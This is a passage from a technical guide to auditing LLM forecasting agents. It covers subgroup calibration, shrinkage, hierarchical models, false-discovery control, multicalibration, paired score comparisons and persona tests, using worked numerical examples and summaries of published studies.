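Breaking scores down by one factor can be enough to reveal such a fault. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compares the calibration of language models across languages. LLaMA3 was calibrated only in English, while Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. Only LLaMA3's fault required the breakdown to find, because an audit in English alone would have missed it.

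However, good overall calibration doesn't usually hide large errors that cancel out between groups. Hansen, Devic and colleagues ran 40,000 experiments with ten models on eight datasets for *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* and found that models with good overall calibration tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too. A large gap in a small group is therefore not enough evidence on its own that the forecaster is miscalibrated for that group.

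### What chance does to 240 cells

The firm now runs five agents with four personas, in three regimes and with four sets of sources. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 240 cells, so 1,000 forecasts average about four per cell.

Suppose every one of these forecasts is 70%, and the true probability of each event is also 70%. In about 58 cells all four events will happen, and in about two cells none will. Those two will top a list of cells sorted by apparent error, each seemingly wrong by 70 points. The REL computed cell by cell will average 240 × 0.21 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.05, which is higher than the 0.04 of the agent that really was wrong by 20 points in both groups.

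Correcting each cell to its own observed frequency would make new forecasts worse because it would only add noise, as it would for the calibrated agent with ten values in the previous section. This is overfitting, which means fitting a rule to chance patterns in one sample, so that it fails on the next.

Significance tests alone do not solve the problem. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 240 tests of calibrated cells will produce about 12 false alarms. An analyst can also combine cells, for example by looking at one agent across all personas, or one persona in one regime with any source. There are 599 possible groups, including single cells (6 × 5 × 4 × 5, less one for the whole record). Testing them all at the same level would produce about 30 false alarms, many of them overlapping.

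### Choosing groups and measures

Before it looks at any outcomes, the firm should write down a short list of groups and a reason for including each one. A good reason is that the firm would act differently if the forecasts in that group turned out to be miscalibrated. For example, it might stop using a persona or bet less in volatile markets.

The natural groups to test first are each agent, persona, regime and set of sources, 16 in all. If the firm spreads its forecasts evenly, each agent has 200 and each persona 250. With 250 independent forecasts, a test at the 5% level would detect an average bias of about 8 percentage points four times in five. In a cell of four forecasts, the bias would have to be over 60 points to be detected as often. Combinations such as one agent in one regime are worth testing later, and only where there is a specific suspicion or plenty of data.

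The simplest thing to estimate in each group is the mean bias, which is the lean before squaring:

Mean bias = average forecast − share of events that happened

A mean bias of 0.15 means the probabilities were 15 points too high on average. Merkle and Hartman note that the squared bias is often close to zero even when the bias is not. In their example, a forecaster averages 50% for events that happen 40% of the time, and the squared bias, summed over both answers, is only 0.02. The unsquared bias is easier to read, and its sign shows whether the probabilities were too high or too low.

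The calibration slope covers the cases that lean cannot, which are mixed questions and agents that are too extreme in both directions. It comes from fitting a line to the log-odds, which are the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p):

Log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the forecast

A calibrated agent has a = 0 and b = 1. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, events forecast at 90% happen 75% of the time, because the odds of 9 to 1 shrink to their square root, 3 to 1. Events forecast at 10% happen 25% of the time. A slope b below 1 indicates overconfidence, and a slope above 1 indicates underconfidence. Reversing a question's wording changes the sign of the log-odds on both sides of the equation, which leaves b unchanged as long as a is 0.

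Estimating the slope takes more data than you would expect from its simple formula. For a calibrated group whose forecasts are spread evenly from 5% to 95%, the slope's standard error is about 0.13 with 250 forecasts and about 0.6 with 12. A full decomposition of a small group is even less informative. If 12 forecasts take six different values, a calibrated agent will have a REL of about 0.1 on average. REL and RES by group are worth computing only for groups with several hundred forecasts.

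### Exploring and confirming

A short list will miss faults that nobody expected, so the firm should also search the record freely, but keep that search separate from its confirmatory analysis. A confirmatory analysis tests a claim that someone wrote down before seeing the data. In an exploratory analysis, the analyst looks for claims worth testing, and the p-values are too low because they don't account for all the other patterns the analyst would have noticed.

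In his comparison of forecasting agents, Murphy describes his tests as exploratory and does not adjust for the number of tests. He reports nine figures for his agent's lead over a baseline of market prices and past frequencies, split by question type and round. On data questions such as share prices, the lead was 5.7 points of Brier Index in the first round (p < 0.001) and 3.2 points in the second (p between 0.01 and 0.05). Only the first-round lead would still be significant after a strict correction for nine tests.

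Suppose the firm searches its record and finds that the "veteran lobbyist" persona appears to overstate probabilities by 25 points in volatile markets, based on 20 forecasts. The firm writes down the group, the direction of the error and the date from which new forecasts will count. Over the next few months it collects 60 more forecasts in the group, enough to estimate the mean bias with a standard error of about 6 points. If the new forecasts alone show a bias near 25 points, the fault is real. If they show 4 points, the firm should treat the original finding as chance. The original 20 forecasts are left out of the test because the group was singled out for its large error in them, which may have been partly luck.

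A firm that cannot wait for new forecasts to resolve can look for differences between groups in the older half of its record and test them on the newer half. It should split the record by date and keep related questions together. A random split would put questions about the same tariff negotiation in both halves, so a chance difference in one half would seem to be confirmed by the other.

### Shrinkage

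Even on a well-chosen list, some groups will be small. Suppose the firm's forecasts are 3 points too high overall, but 15 points too high in one group of 12. Neither figure is a good estimate for the group. Its own 15 points could easily be luck, while the overall 3 points ignores the possibility that the group is different. Shrinkage takes a weighted average of the two:

Shrunken bias = overall bias + w × (group's bias − overall bias)

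w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of forecasts in the group, σ² is the variance of a single outcome around its probability (about 0.2 for typical questions), and τ is the standard deviation of the true biases across groups. If the firm used the overall bias for every group, its mean squared error would be τ², because the groups differ. If it used each group's own figure, sampling error would make the mean squared error σ²/n. Weighting the two estimates by the inverse of these errors gives the formula.

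Suppose τ is 0.05, so that most groups lie within 10 points of the overall bias. For the group of 12, σ²/n is 0.0167 and

w = 0.0025 ÷ (0.0025 + 0.0167) = 0.13

Shrunken bias = 0.03 + 0.13 × 0.12 = 0.046

The estimate falls from 15 points to less than 5. With 300 forecasts, σ²/n would be 0.00067, so w would be 0.79 and the estimate would stay at about 0.125. With these values of σ² and τ, the weight is n ÷ (n + 80), so a group needs 80 forecasts before its own record gets half the weight.

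| Forecasts in the group | Weight on its own record | Shrunken bias | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.13 | 0.046 | −0.05 to 0.14 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| 300 | 0.79 | 0.125 | 0.08 to 0.17 |

If forecasts in a group depend on each other, n should be the effective sample size. For 300 forecasts that carry only as much information as 115 independent ones, like the 60 clusters of five in the previous section, the shrunken bias would be 0.10.

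The firm has to estimate τ from the record. Suppose 20 groups have 100 forecasts each, and their measured biases have a standard deviation of 0.067, or a variance of 0.0045. Sampling error accounts for 0.2 ÷ 100 = 0.002 of that. The remaining 0.0025 is τ², which makes τ 0.05. If the expected sampling variance equals or exceeds the measured variance, the firm sets τ to zero and uses the overall figure for every group. With only three regimes the estimate is nearly useless, since a variance computed from three groups has a standard error about as large as the variance itself. The firm then has to assume a plausible range for τ and check whether its conclusions change within that range.

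### A hierarchical model with crossed effects

If you shrink estimates one factor at a time, you can attribute bias to the wrong factor. Suppose agent A's forecasts are 10 points too high, agent B is calibrated, and personas make no difference. If the lobbyist persona ran on A four times in five and the economist persona only one time in five, the lobbyist's forecasts will average 8 points too high and the economist's will average 2 points too high.

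A hierarchical logistic model estimates all the factors together:

Log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the forecast + agent effect + persona effect + regime effect + source effect

Statisticians call these effects crossed because any agent can occur with any persona, regime or source. The model assumes that the five agent effects come from a normal distribution with mean zero and its own standard deviation, and treats the other three factors the same way. It estimates the four standard deviations from the data and uses them to shrink each effect toward zero. The model describes 240 cells with 16 effects, so it can give an estimate for a cell with no forecasts. It separates A's error from the lobbyist's by comparing personas within each agent, which is impossible if a persona has run on only one agent.

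The following invented results, with a = 0 and b = 1, show how to read such a model:

| Factor | Standard deviation of effects | Largest effect | How often events forecast at 80% happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.30 | Agent C: −0.40 | 73% |
| Persona | 0.05 | Lobbyist: +0.03 | 80% |
| Regime | 0.20 | Volatile market: −0.25 | 76% |
| Source | 0.10 | No search: −0.08 | 79% |

The auditor looks first at the standard deviations, which show that the choice of agent matters most and that personas hardly matter. To interpret a single effect, the auditor converts it into a probability. A forecast of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, and subtracting 0.40 for agent C gives 0.99, so events that C forecasts at 80% should happen about 73% of the time. If the 90% interval for C's effect runs from −0.65 to −0.15, the interval for that frequency is about 68% to 77%. The same effect would lower 50% to 40% but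 95% only to 93%, so a report should say which forecast the converted effect applies to. For agent C in volatile markets, the agent and regime effects add up to −0.65, so events forecast at 80% should happen about 68% of the time.

Adding the effects assumes that volatility affects every agent equally. The firm can test this by including an effect for each pair of agent and regime. If the standard deviation of these effects is close to zero, the simple sum is adequate. The slope b can also vary by agent, and it should when the questions are mixed, because an effect that raises or lowers every probability is hard to interpret if "yes" means different things on different questions.

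The model treats each row as a separate outcome, so if five agents each answer a question under four personas, it counts one outcome 20 times and shrinks the group estimates too little. Adding a separate effect for each question does not help, because all 20 rows have the same outcome and the estimated spread between questions would grow without limit. A cautious remedy is to weight each row by 1/20 and compute the intervals by resampling whole clusters of questions.

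Murphy tried a simpler version of this model on his own forecasts. It gave each question source, such as Polymarket or share prices, its own offset and kept the offsets close to zero. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, the Brier Index rose by 0.98 points with the offsets and by 0.72 with a single correction for all questions. When the agent did not see market prices, the gains were 1.80 and 1.48. Most of the gain in both cases came from the correction shared by all groups. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, he found no statistically clear gain from correction.

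### When shrinkage hides a faulty group

Shrinkage works well when the groups resemble each other and differ only moderately, but badly when one group has a fault of its own. Suppose a typo in one persona's instructions makes the model give the probability that the event will not happen, and the persona's first 12 forecasts turn out 40 points too high. With τ at 0.05, the shrunken estimate is less than 8 points, and a reader of the final table would see nothing alarming.

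The auditor can catch this by comparing each raw figure with the range the model predicts. For a group of 12, sampling error and true variation give a standard deviation of √(0.0167 + 0.0025), or about 14 points. A bias of 40 points is 37 points above the overall figure, or 2.7 standard deviations. That is unusual enough among 16 groups to justify reading the persona's instructions and its individual forecasts. The firm should therefore publish raw and shrunken estimates side by side.

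A distribution with heavier tails than the normal, such as Student's t, also helps. It shrinks ordinary groups about as much but leaves extreme ones closer to their raw values. With 12 forecasts it helps only a little, because the data are still compatible with a modest bias. If the firm knows in advance that a group is different, such as an agent running on an experimental model, it should leave that group out of the common distribution and estimate it separately.

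### Controlling false discoveries

Shrinkage improves estimates of how large each group's error is. The firm may also want a list of groups to investigate, with some control over how many are false alarms.

The strictest common method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 16 groups, a p-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ 16, or about 0.003. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across the 16 groups to at most 5%, but real faults often go undetected.

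The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged groups that are in fact calibrated. The auditor chooses a tolerable rate, say 10%, and sorts the p-values from lowest to highest. The limit for the k-th p-value is

k ÷ number of tests × tolerable rate

The auditor finds the last p-value that is within its limit and flags that group and all those before it. Suppose the six lowest of 16 p-values are as follows, and the other ten are above 0.10:

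| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.060 |
| Limit | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.038 |

The procedure flags four groups. Five have p-values below 0.05, and the Bonferroni correction would leave only one. A false discovery rate of 10% is usually the better choice for an audit, because a flag leads to a closer look rather than an immediate penalty.

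The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction, but tests on overlapping groups may not meet either condition. A stricter version, which holds under any form of dependence, divides the tolerable rate by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/16, or about 3.4. It would flag only one group here.

Correcting for multiple comparisons does not help if the breakdown is too fine. In a cell with four forecasts of 70%, the lowest possible result is that none of the events happens, which has a probability of 0.0081. The Bonferroni limit for 240 cells is 0.0002, so this cell could never be flagged for overconfidence, however bad the agent was.

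Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose a single statistic for the worst group. They sort each group's forecasts from lowest to highest and keep a running total of outcome minus forecast. The distance between the total's highest and lowest points, divided by the number of forecasts, measures the largest error that builds up over any range of probabilities, without bins. They divide this error by the standard deviation that sampling error would give the group's mean bias if the group were calibrated, and take the largest result across groups. They found that the statistic was noisy without that division, because small groups produce large errors by chance. They suggest a minimum group size of about ten forecasts, which is low, since a group of ten would get a weight of only 11% in the shrinkage example.

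*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) explains that the measure itself gives the size of the miscalibration, while dividing it by its standard deviation gives the strength of the evidence. In the paper's example, two forecasters both have an error of 0.05, but this is 20 standard deviations for one and only two for the other. A large calibrated group averages about 1.6 standard deviations, so two is unremarkable.

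The largest value across many groups tends to be higher than the value for any single group chosen in advance, even when the agent is well calibrated. The auditor can estimate how much higher by simulating outcomes from the agent's stated probabilities, as in a test of the whole record, and computing the worst-group statistic each time. This accounts for the number of groups and their overlap without a formula. If the agent is known to be miscalibrated overall, the simulation should use probabilities corrected for that common error. Otherwise, a low p-value may only reflect the overall miscalibration rather than differences between groups.

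### Multicalibration

The firm might go further and ask for one set of probabilities that is calibrated in all its groups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call this multicalibration. They were concerned about fairness. For example, a lender could give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. The forecasts could be calibrated for the community as a whole and still harm the members who could easily repay.

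Forecasts are calibrated on one group, within a tolerance α, if for each stated probability v, the true probabilities of the group's events with that forecast average within α of v. A share α of the group is exempt, because some probabilities occur too rarely to check. Forecasts are α-multicalibrated on a list of groups if they meet this standard in every group on the list.

With α at 0.05, events forecast at 80%, apart from the exempt share, must have an average probability between 75% and 85% for central bank questions, for legislation, for volatile markets and for each agent. The standard covers central bank questions in volatile markets only if that combination is also on the list. Groups may overlap, but like regimes, they must be identifiable when the forecast is made.

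The algorithm takes one group and one narrow range of forecasts, and compares the average forecast with how often the events happened. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, it shifts all the forecasts in that group and range by the gap. It then moves to the next combination, skipping any with too few forecasts. Because groups overlap, a correction for volatile markets may upset the calibration of agent C, so the algorithm repeats until a full pass finds nothing to correct.

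The loop must end because each correction brings the forecasts closer to the true probabilities. If a correction moves a share s of all forecasts by an accurately measured gap d, the mean squared distance from the true probabilities falls by s × d². In the opening example, moving the central bank forecasts from 70% to 90% lowers it by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, and moving the legislative ones to 50% lowers it by another 0.02. Together they remove the 0.04 of error that pooling had hidden.

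Measuring the gaps accurately is the step that needs the most data. Every correction changes which forecasts share a probability, so each check depends on the results of earlier ones, and an analyst who keeps using the same data will eventually correct gaps that are due to chance. Using fresh data for every step would prevent this but require far more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead limit what the algorithm can learn about the particular sample. The algorithm submits a guess for a group's frequency, and a procedure with added random noise usually just confirms that the guess is close enough, and otherwise supplies a new estimate.

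Their upper limit on the number of settled forecasts this requires grows in proportion to

log(number of groups) ÷ (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where γ is the share of the record in the smallest group. For 16 groups, a tolerance of 0.05 and a smallest group with a fifth of the forecasts, the expression comes to more than 400 million. For a weaker standard that asks only for a low mean bias in every group, the corresponding expression is log(number of groups) ÷ (α² × γ), which is about 5,500. Both figures leave out constant factors, so only the contrast between them is informative. It strongly favours checking mean bias first.

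Later algorithms need far less data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures the error by ECE and proves that the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε³ for an error of ε, if the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration needs only 1/ε², because a forecaster can achieve it by forecasting the base rate for every question. For an error of 0.05, these expressions give 8,000 and 400 samples, again ignoring constants. Measured the same way, the 2017 algorithm needs 1/ε⁷, or 1.3 billion. If the list of groups is fixed, the requirement is 1/ε² multiplied by the number of cells the groups create, which is 96,000 for the firm's 240 cells.

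Checking for multicalibration can also be hard. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating the multicalibration error of existing forecasts can take more computation than producing multicalibrated ones. This difficulty arises when a rule defines a vast number of possible groups, but an auditor with 16 named groups can check each one.

### Multicalibration in use

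Tax and colleagues built MCGrad for Meta, where data are plentiful. Users name features such as age and country, and the program uses decision trees to find the miscalibrated groups. To guard against overfitting, it fits corrections on one part of the data, tests them on another, and stops when another round would worsen the test result. If the first round would do so, the original forecasts stay unchanged. The program also does not form groups whose forecasts contain too little information, measured by the sum of p(1 − p), which is small when the forecasts are near 0% or 100%. Without this rule, it could find a few dozen very low forecasts with no "yes" outcomes and correct them all to zero.

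In live comparisons at Meta, MCGrad did significantly better than a standard correction without groups on 24 of 27 models. Meta reported these results itself, and they come from systems that receive enormous numbers of outcomes within hours or days. A firm with 1,000 settled forecasts can use the same safeguards but shouldn't expect the same gains.

Fedorova and colleagues applied multicalibration to language models. They grouped Qwen3-8B's answers by topic and by features of its written reasoning, such as expressions of uncertainty or revisions of earlier claims. A second language model labelled these features. On four sets of factual questions, adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score on new answers by 4.5% to 15.0%. Correcting by reasoning groups alone also improved calibration within topics more than a single correction for all answers did. The model's errors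 apparently depended on how it had reasoned as well as on the topic.

The firm could record the same features for its forecasting agents, since the reasoning exists before the outcome. It is uncertain whether they would help, because a factual question has an answer the model may know, while a forecast can be wrong even when the reasoning is sound. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, a single correction for all answers reduced the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.137. Correcting by topic group reduced it to 0.127, and correcting by topic and reasoning groups together reduced it to 0.112. The single correction accounted for about four-fifths of the total improvement.

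## Comparing agents and personas

The firm has to compare Brier scores to decide which agent to keep or whether a persona is worth having, because knowing where each agent is miscalibrated isn't enough to decide either. The differences between scores are often so small that a few surprising outcomes could account for them.

### Paired differences

The most precise comparison has both agents forecast the same questions at the same moment. If one agent forecasts on Monday and the other on Thursday, three days of news may explain the gap. For each question, the auditor subtracts one agent's squared error from the other's, and then averages the differences. Six invented questions show the arithmetic:

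| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent A's forecast | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Agent B's forecast | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A's squared error | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| B's squared error | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| B's error minus A's | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.13 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

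A's Brier score is 0.178 and B's is 0.212, so A leads by 0.033. If the auditor treated the two scores as unrelated samples, the standard error of the lead would be 0.113. But both agents did badly on questions 3 and 6 and well on questions 1, 2 and 4, so the question-by-question differences between them vary much less than their errors do. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.089, and dividing it by √6 gives a standard error of 0.036. An unpaired comparison would need nearly ten times as many questions to be as precise. Even with pairing, A's lead is less than one standard error, so six questions don't show which agent is better.

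Pairing helps this much because the question usually affects the score far more than the agent does. In a ForecastBench study, Murphy analysed nearly 24,000 scores from 12 configurations, each run about five times on 400 questions. Question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation and the choice of configuration for only 2.7%. The remaining 35%, which pairing does not remove, mixes differences between runs with cases in which a configuration suited some questions better than others.

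Pairing also changes the comparison between Murphy's agent and Grok 4.20, which entered only one of his two rounds. Murphy's agent had a Brier Index of 73.3% over both rounds, 2.8 points above Grok's. On the questions both answered, its lead was 1.4 points, and the paired test gave a p-value of 0.51.

The auditor also has to choose the right unit to resample. Murphy's 200 data questions settled at up to three dates each, which gave 591 outcomes. In his comparisons with outside agents, he resampled single outcomes, although a share that has fallen after 30 days will often still be down after 90. The p-values for those comparisons are therefore probably somewhat too low. When he compared versions of his own agent, he resampled whole questions, which is safer.

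One of those comparisons tested the running summary that his agent keeps while it searches. Adding the summary raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.0 points with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.4, the index fell by 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.86 points to almost zero. A firm that adopts an improved procedure should therefore test it on its own model.

The firm should also decide which measure it will use for the comparison before seeing the results, because an auditor who chose afterwards could pick the winner when measures disagree. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of a model trained with different scoring rules as the reward, using 965 new questions and five runs on each. In paired tests, four of the trained versions had better Brier scores than the original model at the 1% level. The version trained on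 the Brier score had the best Brier score, but the one trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest ECE.

### When agents answered different questions

Agents that joined at different times may share few questions or none. ForecastBench faces this problem all the time, and Kučinskas and colleagues note that the Brier scores they report from it include an adjustment for question difficulty. An additive model shows how such an adjustment can work. Murphy sets one out for the Brier Index, and for Brier scores it reads:

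Score = overall average + agent effect + question effect + remainder

The program starts with a guess for the agent effects. It estimates each question's effect from the scores of the agents that answered it, after subtracting those agents' effects. It then estimates each agent's effect from its scores on the questions it answered, after subtracting the question effects, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

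Suppose agent A answered only an easy round and scored 0.09, while agent B answered only a hard round and scored 0.17. Agent C answered both and scored 0.10 and 0.20. A has the best raw score. But C's results suggest that the hard round adds 0.10 to a score, so on questions of average difficulty A would have scored 0.14, B 0.12 and C 0.15. B now looks best. If all three had answered both rounds, the adjustment would not have changed the differences between them.

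The model assumes that a hard question is harder by the same amount for every forecaster. Murphy's agent doesn't fit this assumption on questions about French temperatures, which it answers with a statistical model instead of the language model. Its Brier Index on those questions was 60.8%, compared with 51.0% for Cassi AI's system. A round with many temperature questions would favour Murphy's agent, and a single figure for the round's difficulty couldn't correct for that.

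An agent can also gain by choosing its questions. If it skips every question on which it finds no news, the adjustment may not compensate, because other agents may have found plenty of news on those questions, so they don't look hard. The adjustment also depends on the agents that link the rounds. In the example, C is the only link. If C malfunctioned during the second round, that round would look harder than it was, and B would get undeserved credit.

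### The edge over a market price

When every question has a market price, the firm can compare each agent with the market instead of estimating difficulty. The agent's edge on a question is the market's squared error minus its own. With a market price b, a forecast p and an outcome y, the squares of y cancel:

Edge = (b − y)² − (p − y)² = b² − p² − 2y(b − p)

Only y is uncertain. If the event has a true probability q, the variance of y is q(1 − q), so

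Variance of the edge = 4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive this formula in their paper on Foresight Arena, the contest in which agents commit to forecasts on a blockchain. For an agent that repeats the price, both the edge and its variance are zero. The further an agent's forecast is from the price, the more the agent can gain and the noisier its score becomes. The formula also applies to two agents that answer the same questions, with the second agent's forecast replacing b.

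The number of questions needed to detect a true edge follows from the variance:

Questions needed = 6.18 × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)² ÷ edge²

The factor 6.18 gives an 80% chance of detecting the edge with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume that every event has a 50% chance and that the agent always differs from the market by 15 points:

| True edge | Questions needed |
|---|---|
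| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.03 | 155 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. A two-sided test, which would also detect an agent that is worse than the market, needs about 440 questions instead of 348. The formula also treats the questions as independent, and if they came in clusters of five with a correlation of 0.4, as in the earlier example, the firm would need about 900. Events with a 10% chance have less random variation, so about 125 questions would be enough for the same edge. If the gap to the market varies, the firm should use the average squared gap.

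An edge of 0.02 is also harder to achieve than it sounds. If the market is off by 15 percentage points on every question and the agent is exactly right, the edge is 0.15², or 0.0225. For an agent that is exactly right about events with even odds, the number of questions needed to detect the edge is 6.18 divided by the square of the gap between the agent's and the market's probabilities, or about 2,500 questions for a gap of 5 points.

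Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest scoring only the questions on which the agent clearly disagrees with the market. This would raise the average edge without adding evidence. A question on which the agent repeats the market price adds neither edge nor noise, so leaving it out hardly changes the ratio of the average edge to its standard error.

The paper's leaderboard lists versions of Claude, GPT and Grok, but these are placeholders in the simulation, so the leaderboard doesn't show how well any of these models forecast.

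### One model in five arrangements

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov have since published an experiment on how agents should work together. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same 100 Polymarket questions in five arrangements. All the questions settled after the model's stated training cutoff.

| Arrangement | How it works | Brier score | REL | RES | Cost per question |
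|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | One agent researches, the next analyses, a third forecasts | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
| Ensemble | Three agents forecast separately and a program combines the results | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator | A planner divides the question among specialists and combines their answers | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | $0.31 |
| Debate | Three agents criticise each other's forecasts and revise them over two rounds | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
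| Consensus | Three agents revise until they nearly agree, for at most three rounds | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |
| Market price | | 0.152 | | | |

The agents could see the market price and its history but could not search the web. The experiment therefore measured how each arrangement changed a price that already reflected more recent news than the model had. None improved on the price. The largest shortfall, 0.029 for consensus, was just under two standard errors.

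The REL values don't show that any arrangement was miscalibrated. A calibrated forecaster with 100 evenly spread forecasts would have an average REL of 0.017, and the observed values, from 0.013 to 0.026, are within normal chance variation around that average. The benchmark is reasonable because the researchers chose markets spread roughly evenly over the range of prices.

Before the experiment, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted whether each arrangement would have a high or low REL and RES. They count three of the five predictions as upheld. They write that the orchestrator had the highest REL and the pipeline the highest RES, but in their table, consensus has the highest REL and the orchestrator the highest RES. The values are so noisy that their order is weak evidence for or against the predictions. To support their prediction about consensus, they also cite two agents from the Foresight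 Arena paper as an empirical observation, although those agents were simulated.

Paired tests on the 94 questions that all five arrangements completed found no significant difference between any two arrangements. The lowest of the ten p-values was 0.075, and the Bonferroni threshold for ten tests is 0.005. Bootstrap intervals gave slightly more evidence of differences. Three of the 95% intervals excluded zero, all in comparisons where consensus did worse, but no 99% interval did.

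Two questions account for about 0.011 of the 0.028 difference in Brier score between the best arrangement, the pipeline, and the worst, consensus. The consensus agents gave the actress Renate Reinsve a 35% chance of an Oscar nomination, while the market was at 87% and the other arrangements were between 83% and 87%. On a question about the oil price, the pipeline forecast 85% and consensus forecast 15%. Both events happened. If neither had, most of the pipeline's lead would have disappeared.

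Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that it would take 387 to 483 questions to distinguish consensus from the other arrangements after correcting for ten tests. Most of the remaining pairs would take between 1,100 and 2,500. These estimates assume that the true gaps are the same size as the observed ones. The largest of ten observed gaps is probably partly due to chance, so a firm planning such a test should allow for more questions.

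The arrangements differ most clearly in cost. The pipeline cost more than three times as much per question as the ensemble, and its improvement of 0.006 may be due to chance. On this evidence, a firm would have reason to start with the ensemble, although the costs also depend on how the researchers wrote the software.

Each arrangement also had its own role instructions, and the researchers did not test other wordings, so some of the differences could come from the wording rather than the arrangement. Comparisons of personas have the same problem.

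### Isolating a persona

A sound test of a persona changes only the role. The model version, questions, time and all other instructions stay the same, and one condition has no persona. The sources must also be the same, since a "veteran lobbyist" that runs its own searches may read different articles from a "cautious economist". A program can collect the articles once for each question and give every persona the same file. The firm can run a second test in which each persona runs its own searches to see whether a persona also finds better information.

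Each persona needs several runs per question, because a model's answers vary even with the same instructions. In Murphy's tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the runs on a market question had an average standard deviation of 9.4 points without the running summary and 3.0 points with it. At 9.4 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 13 points from chance alone. Averaging five runs for each persona reduces this to about 6 points.

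The firm also needs a paraphrase control, which shows how much any change of wording matters. It writes each persona in several ways that mean the same, such as "You are a cautious economist" and "You work as an economist and avoid rash conclusions". Suppose that over 300 questions, four wordings of each persona give these average forecasts:

| Persona | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average |
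|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 50.5% | 51.5% | 52.5% | 53.5% | 52% |
| Lobbyist | 53.5% | 54.5% | 55.5% | 56.5% | 55% |

The lobbyist's forecasts are 3 points higher on average. The forecasts vary across wordings of the same persona with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. This gives the difference a standard error of 0.9 points, so the role probably has an effect. With a single wording for each persona, the firm could have found any difference from 0 to 6 points and attributed all of it to the role.

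This part of the test needs no outcomes, so the firm can complete it in a day. Testing whether the shift improves the forecasts takes much longer. Suppose the forecasts without a persona are all 3 points too low, and the lobbyist persona raises them by exactly 3 points. The Brier score improves by only 0.0009, and for events with even odds the firm would need about 6,900 settled questions to detect this. About 1,700 would be enough to detect that the original forecasts are too low on average. Mean bias is therefore the better measure for a persona that shifts all forecasts in one direction.

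### What studies of personas have found

Most of the available evidence shows small effects. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 37 changes to a plain request for a probability. They used four models from 2024 and 100 ForecastBench questions that settled in December of that year. A second experiment added two reasoning models and tested longer prompts. These are some of the changes in Brier score compared with the plain request, where a negative number is an improvement:

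| Change to the prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecaster persona, short version | −0.001 |
| Superforecaster persona, long version (second experiment) | −0.002 |
| Re-read the question | −0.005 |
| Repeat the question before answering | −0.006 |
| Paraphrase the question | −0.008 |
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
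| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

Only the last two changes were statistically significant, and both made the forecasts worse. Telling the model it was a superforecaster helped less than telling it to repeat the question, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. The standard error was about 0.005, so the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of 0.01 from the persona.

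The short persona made the forecasts more extreme but not measurably more accurate. Forecasts made with it were 17.1 points from 50% on average, compared with 13.4 points for the plain request, while the mean forecast stayed at 45.3%.

The study also shows why the unit of analysis matters. When Schoenegger and colleagues treated the models' answers to the same question as independent, three prompts did significantly better than the plain request. The improvements were no longer significant in the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and models. That analysis may be too strict, however, because the researchers seem to have applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction twice. For the prompt about 100 similar cases, the z-value of −2.56 corresponds to an uncorrected p-value of 0.01, but the table lists 0.128 as the uncorrected value and 0.774 as the corrected one. With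 a single correction the p-value would be 0.128, which is still not significant.

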